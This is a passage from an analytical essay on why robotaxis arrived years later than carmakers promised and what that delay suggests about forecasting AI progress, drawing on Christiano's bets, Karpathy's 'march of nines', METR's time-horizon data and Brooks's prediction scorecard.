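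Ford began to retreat from its forecast before the deadline. In April 2019, less than two weeks before Musk promised a million robotaxis, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Argo AI, the startup Ford had funded to build its self-driving system, ran cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in 2022, with its own employees as passengers. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo that October, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Hackett's successor, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off".

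General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, a little over two years later than General Motors had forecast. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and cited growing competition and the cost of expansion.

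The ride-hailing companies stopped developing their own self-driving cars earlier. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, Chris Urmson's company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in 2021. In 2025 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

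The executives' 2015 consensus was more accurate than most of the promises their companies made later. Robotaxis became a large business in the United States about ten years after that consensus, and nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself without supervision.

### Competition, fundraising and share prices

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, gave direct evidence in 2016 that competition drove the spending. He told Business Insider that if a rival launched a cheaper service first, "Uber is no longer a thing". This explains why Uber hurried, but it doesn't explain why the company expected 75,000 cars by 2019.

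Early dates also helped companies raise money. Six months after General Motors named 2019 as its target, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and General Motors' shares rose about 13% that day. The fund would pay $1.35 billion of that only once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. It never did, and General Motors invested that amount itself in 2022.

Tesla held its Autonomy Day two days before reporting a quarterly loss of $702 million and ten days before announcing a sale of shares and bonds that raised about $2.7 billion. CNBC reported that Musk told investors during the sale that self-driving would make Tesla worth $500 billion.

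Tesla also sold customers a package based on the forecast, called Full Self-Driving. Some owners of HW3 cars paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for it, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Musk now says they can transfer it to a new car at a discount, but has not given the terms. His pay depends partly on putting a million robotaxis into operation, but shareholders approved that target in November 2025, so it could not have influenced what he said in 2019.

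It is conjecture that any of these leaders named dates they did not believe. Uber's internal estimates are evidence against it, at least for Uber, because figures that were not meant for the public were as optimistic as anything its rivals announced. (Managers can of course exaggerate to their own boards to protect a budget.)

Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most rides within five years. When Lyft went public in 2019, its prospectus, for which it was legally liable, gave a goal of ten years, moving the date from 2021 to 2029. Legal caution may explain some of that change, but so may Herzberg's death and the slow progress in the intervening years.

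Commercial pressure more plausibly affected which forecasts people heard. A company that expected driverless taxis in 2030 had little reason to hold a press event, while one that expected them in 2021 could attract investors, engineers and headlines by saying so. That would produce a cluster of early dates even if every executive was sincere. But the companies were also watching the same rapid improvement in image recognition, and may have made the same technical mistake. The timing of their announcements fits both explanations.

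## What the delay says about forecasting AI

### A bet at even odds

Few people who named dates for self-driving cars said how sure they were, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano did. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would operate in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%, but by 2018 he had lowered it to under 50%.

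He lost. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted, because San Francisco still had a waiting list. That month Christiano made a new forecast that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in 10 of the 50 largest US cities by January 2026. This was his median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late.

Waymo reached ten metro areas in early 2026. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities by population, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service covers it, so the count is still ten. However, Waymo didn't open Dallas and Houston to everyone until August, so on a strict reading of the condition about the public, the median forecast was probably at least seven months too early.

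The lost bet is weak evidence against the 60% forecast. If 60% was the right figure, Christiano had a 40% chance of losing, and if 30% was right, he had a 70% chance. His loss therefore favors the lower figure by only 1.75 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be 64% confident in the lower one. The dozen bets don't strengthen this evidence, because they all depended on the same event. The evidence would favor the lower figure by more than 20 to 1 only after six independent misses.

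A missed forecast counts much more against a forecaster who was nearly certain. Someone who is 99% sure of success gives a miss a 1% chance, while someone who is 30% sure gives it a 70% chance, so a miss favors the less confident forecast by 70 to 1. Musk expressed near certainty when he said "next year for sure."

Christiano later concluded that the evidence available in 2016 justified a figure of 30–40%, and that he had been too confident after only 10 to 20 hours of study. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He argued that the timing depended on accidents such as the pandemic, which hurt ride-hailing, and that nobody should have been very sure about seven years of technical progress. The miss alone doesn't support his view that the two figures were about equally unreasonable, since a miss was 2.25 times as likely under a 10% forecast as under a 60% one.

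### The march of nines

Many people conclude more broadly from the delay that impressive demonstrations hide how unreliable a system still is. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, a friend at Google's project had taken him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close.

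He explains the years that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He says "every single nine is the same amount of work", and guesses that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold. Suppose a demonstration car completes nine out of ten 10-mile trips, which is about one failure per 100 miles. If every failure hurt someone, the car would need to improve 13,000-fold, or by just over four nines, to match human drivers' 1.3 million miles per reported injury. At the pace Karpathy remembers, that would take seven to ten years. The true gap is smaller because most failures hurt nobody, but the example shows how a perfect ride in 2014 could precede a large service by a decade.

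Some failures also appear only in real use. The blog Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that developers need field trials to gather data for the next software version, and mentions Waymos that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. A more serious failure occurred on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. According to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), stationary Waymos blocked intersections, and the company paused its service. The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, so a failure rate measured on ordinary days would not have predicted the problem.

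Karpathy expects the same march in serious software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee drew a similar parallel in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, writing in January 2025 that the AI industry felt a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018, the year Waymo ordered up to 62,000 minivans. He had begun covering self-driving cars more closely in 2017 because he believed they were about to become a large business.

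Patel replied that much of the decade went into building basic perception and common sense, which current AI models already have, so putting them to a new use may be more like taking a finished robotaxi to another city. He added that a car's software must react almost instantly, which limits the size of the model, and that each new robotaxi requires a new car, whereas another copy of a model costs little. Karpathy doubted that current models already have as much of the needed ability as Patel suggested. But he largely accepted the points about speed and cost, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

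Karpathy's own experience soon provided a stronger counterargument. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents for programming. About three months later he was giving them most of his programming work in plain English, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

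This change is consistent with the march of nines. A programmer who reviews an agent's code is doing the job of a safety driver, and Karpathy had made his claim about code that must not fail. But the change shows that a system can become very useful while it is still many nines short of being safe to leave unsupervised. A robotaxi, by contrast, saves no labor until it can operate without a driver.

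### Is driving a special case?

Christiano thinks people infer too much about AI progress from the delay in self-driving cars. Most driving is easy, and the skill lies in never failing during the rare dangerous moments. A driver makes a long series of snap judgements and can't take any of them back, whereas software engineers can think for as long as they like, write tests and fix what fails.

Tests can make an agent's work much more reliable even if the agent itself doesn't improve. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. If tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, each step is in effect 99.9% reliable, and the chance of finishing without an error rises to 90%. A car on the road can't get this benefit, because the crash has happened by the time anyone detects the error.

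The best reply is that tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. An AI agent also writes code constantly, so even very rare mistakes could come up often. Patel noted that if an agent made one catastrophic error in the equivalent of seven years of human work, that error would arrive in much less than seven years. Christiano partly agrees, saying that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" exists throughout machine learning and that he had underestimated it in other areas too.

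He also questions the assumption that driving is easy and that AI should have mastered it before science or engineering. Humans evolved to perceive their surroundings and react quickly, so driving may be at least as hard for a machine as an engineer's job. If so, slow progress on driving is weak evidence of when other abilities will arrive.

### What specialists expected

The delay would also be less informative if specialists had never believed the early dates. Christiano says that most experts and people in tech he met thought a 50% chance was too high for 2023, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. A high valuation does not require much optimism, since a small chance of a huge business can justify it.

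A survey from the time gives him some support. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts, taken together, to be "just right". The researchers' median date for AI that could outperform people at driving a truck was 2027, much later than Ford's or Lyft's dates, although few of them worked on cars.

However, many insiders were too optimistic. Uber planned internally to have 75,000 self-driving cars on the road by 2019, and after one ride Karpathy thought the technology was close. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. By his count, none of the eighteen that have come due has come true, even late. Christiano's evidence comes from conversations with people who were willing to argue with him, which is a poor sample. Engineers were probably more cautious than their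 bosses, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

In the same month that he lost his bets, Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he most respected in 2023 thought 30% was too low, whereas the specialists he consulted in 2016 had thought his figure for cars was too high. The lesson of self-driving cars could support an earlier date for transformative AI, if it is to trust the people who build the technology, or a later one, if it is to distrust executives with something to sell.

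### Permits and liability

The law does not seem to explain the delay, because robotaxis were slow to arrive even where it allowed them. Arizona let Waymo run cars with nobody at the wheel in November 2017, but the public service took almost three more years. Steve Mahan took his driverless ride in Austin, Texas, in 2015, and Waymo's service there began only in 2025.

California's rules did slow Waymo somewhat. In the summer of 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission postponed its vote on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but it gave permission by August. Permits can explain delays of months in some cities, but not a national delay of five years or more.

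Liability is harder to rule out, because a company can be sued in Arizona too. Cruise lost its California permits after a single crash and never recovered. Any company that fears the same will keep its safety drivers until its cars are much safer than the law demands. But liability adds to Karpathy's explanation more than it competes with it, because it raises the number of nines of reliability a company needs.

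### Progress in driving and in software

The time needed to add each nine of reliability may vary widely between fields. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, uses a measure called the "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-supervised system took about 20 months to double.

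METR counted an hour of Tesla driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. A disengagement happens when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. The data came from a website that combines owners' surveys with data from tracking apps. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave both kinds of road equal weight. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t is about 0.69k, so METR multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69.

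If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the horizon means halving the failures. Adding one nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. The table applies this to METR's rate for Tesla and to the four-month doubling METR found on its own software tasks from 2024.

| | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that pace | Time for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
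| Tesla's supervised driving | 20 months | 8-fold | 5.5 years |
| METR's software tasks | 4 months | 33,000-fold | 13 months |

AI systems don't fail at a constant rate on software tasks, but the curve METR usually fits to their results gives a similar figure, about 15 months per nine. Karpathy could therefore be right that every nine takes equal work, and reliability could still improve four or five times as fast in software as it did at Tesla. By this measure, Tesla gained about one nine in five years, not the two or three he remembers.

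The 20-month driving figure is rough because owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well, and many disengagements aren't needed to prevent an accident. METR also notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but publishes no usable data, so the figure covers only Tesla's product. The software figures, by contrast, come from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score, and METR expects real work to be harder.

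### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions and found that most had been too cautious (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This suggests that AI forecasters are not repeating the carmakers' mistake of expecting progress too soon.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
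| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

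The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events the leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months. In 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis "next year", and they have already taken more than seven years.

Other forecasters did better than Todd's account suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared another group's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The group expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Its one large error, on a test of hacking skills, was also an underestimate, by 20 percentage points. So recent forecasts have ranged from accurate to much too cautious, and Todd found few that were too bold. (One was his own guess of $225 billion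 for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026.)

Lee's comparison has therefore held up badly so far. Self-driving companies repeatedly missed deadlines in the two years after 2018, whereas in the nearly two years since Lee's article, AI progress has exceeded most of the forecasts that Todd checked.

Most of Todd's measures are test scores, though, and self-driving cars also did well in tests. Revenue is better evidence, because customers are paying for AI despite its errors. Todd and most others made cautious forecasts about broader effects, correctly expecting no large change in GDP or employment by now. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions about when AI will match human abilities.

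### The skeptics' record

Skeptics have also been wrong about self-driving cars, and some of their worst mistakes came just before Waymo's growth. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described skeptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco. That April, Mind Matters (2024) listed self-driving cars among systems that were 95% finished but would not be done "for years", because the last few percent usually take as long as the rest. The next month, Waymo was giving five times as many paid rides as a year earlier.

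Lee (2018) described this pattern in advance, writing in *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018* that December that opinion about a new technology tends to be "first too optimistic, then too pessimistic" before it settles near the truth.

Rodney Brooks is the most useful skeptic to check, because he published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, most of them in the form "no earlier than", and has scored them every year since. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 10 major US cities before 2025. Waymo reached that number in early 2026, so his forecast was better than Christiano's. He also predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo is in 15 metro areas now, so he will almost certainly be right.

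Brooks did much worse at forecasting driverless taxi services. In 2018 he wrote that no major city would have a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. He concedes that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date. Because remote staff help the cars, he doesn't count the forecast as a miss and has created a separate category for such cases, "hemming and hawing".

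Brooks is right that a taxi saves less money if it often needs human help. But his 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, and he has not applied the condition consistently. In mid-2026, he agreed in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to count "Waymo style services" toward his 50-city prediction, which would have held whether or not he counted them. If they also count toward his 2032 prediction, that prediction has failed.

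"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than they look, because they fail only if the technology arrives early. Brooks said that nobody would be able to buy a flying car before 2036, and he will score that as correct even if nobody ever sells one. A forecaster who always says "not yet" will build a good record on slow technologies and then miss the ones that speed up.

Tesla may be an example. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By November Tesla was giving rides with no employee in the car, including some in that taxi.
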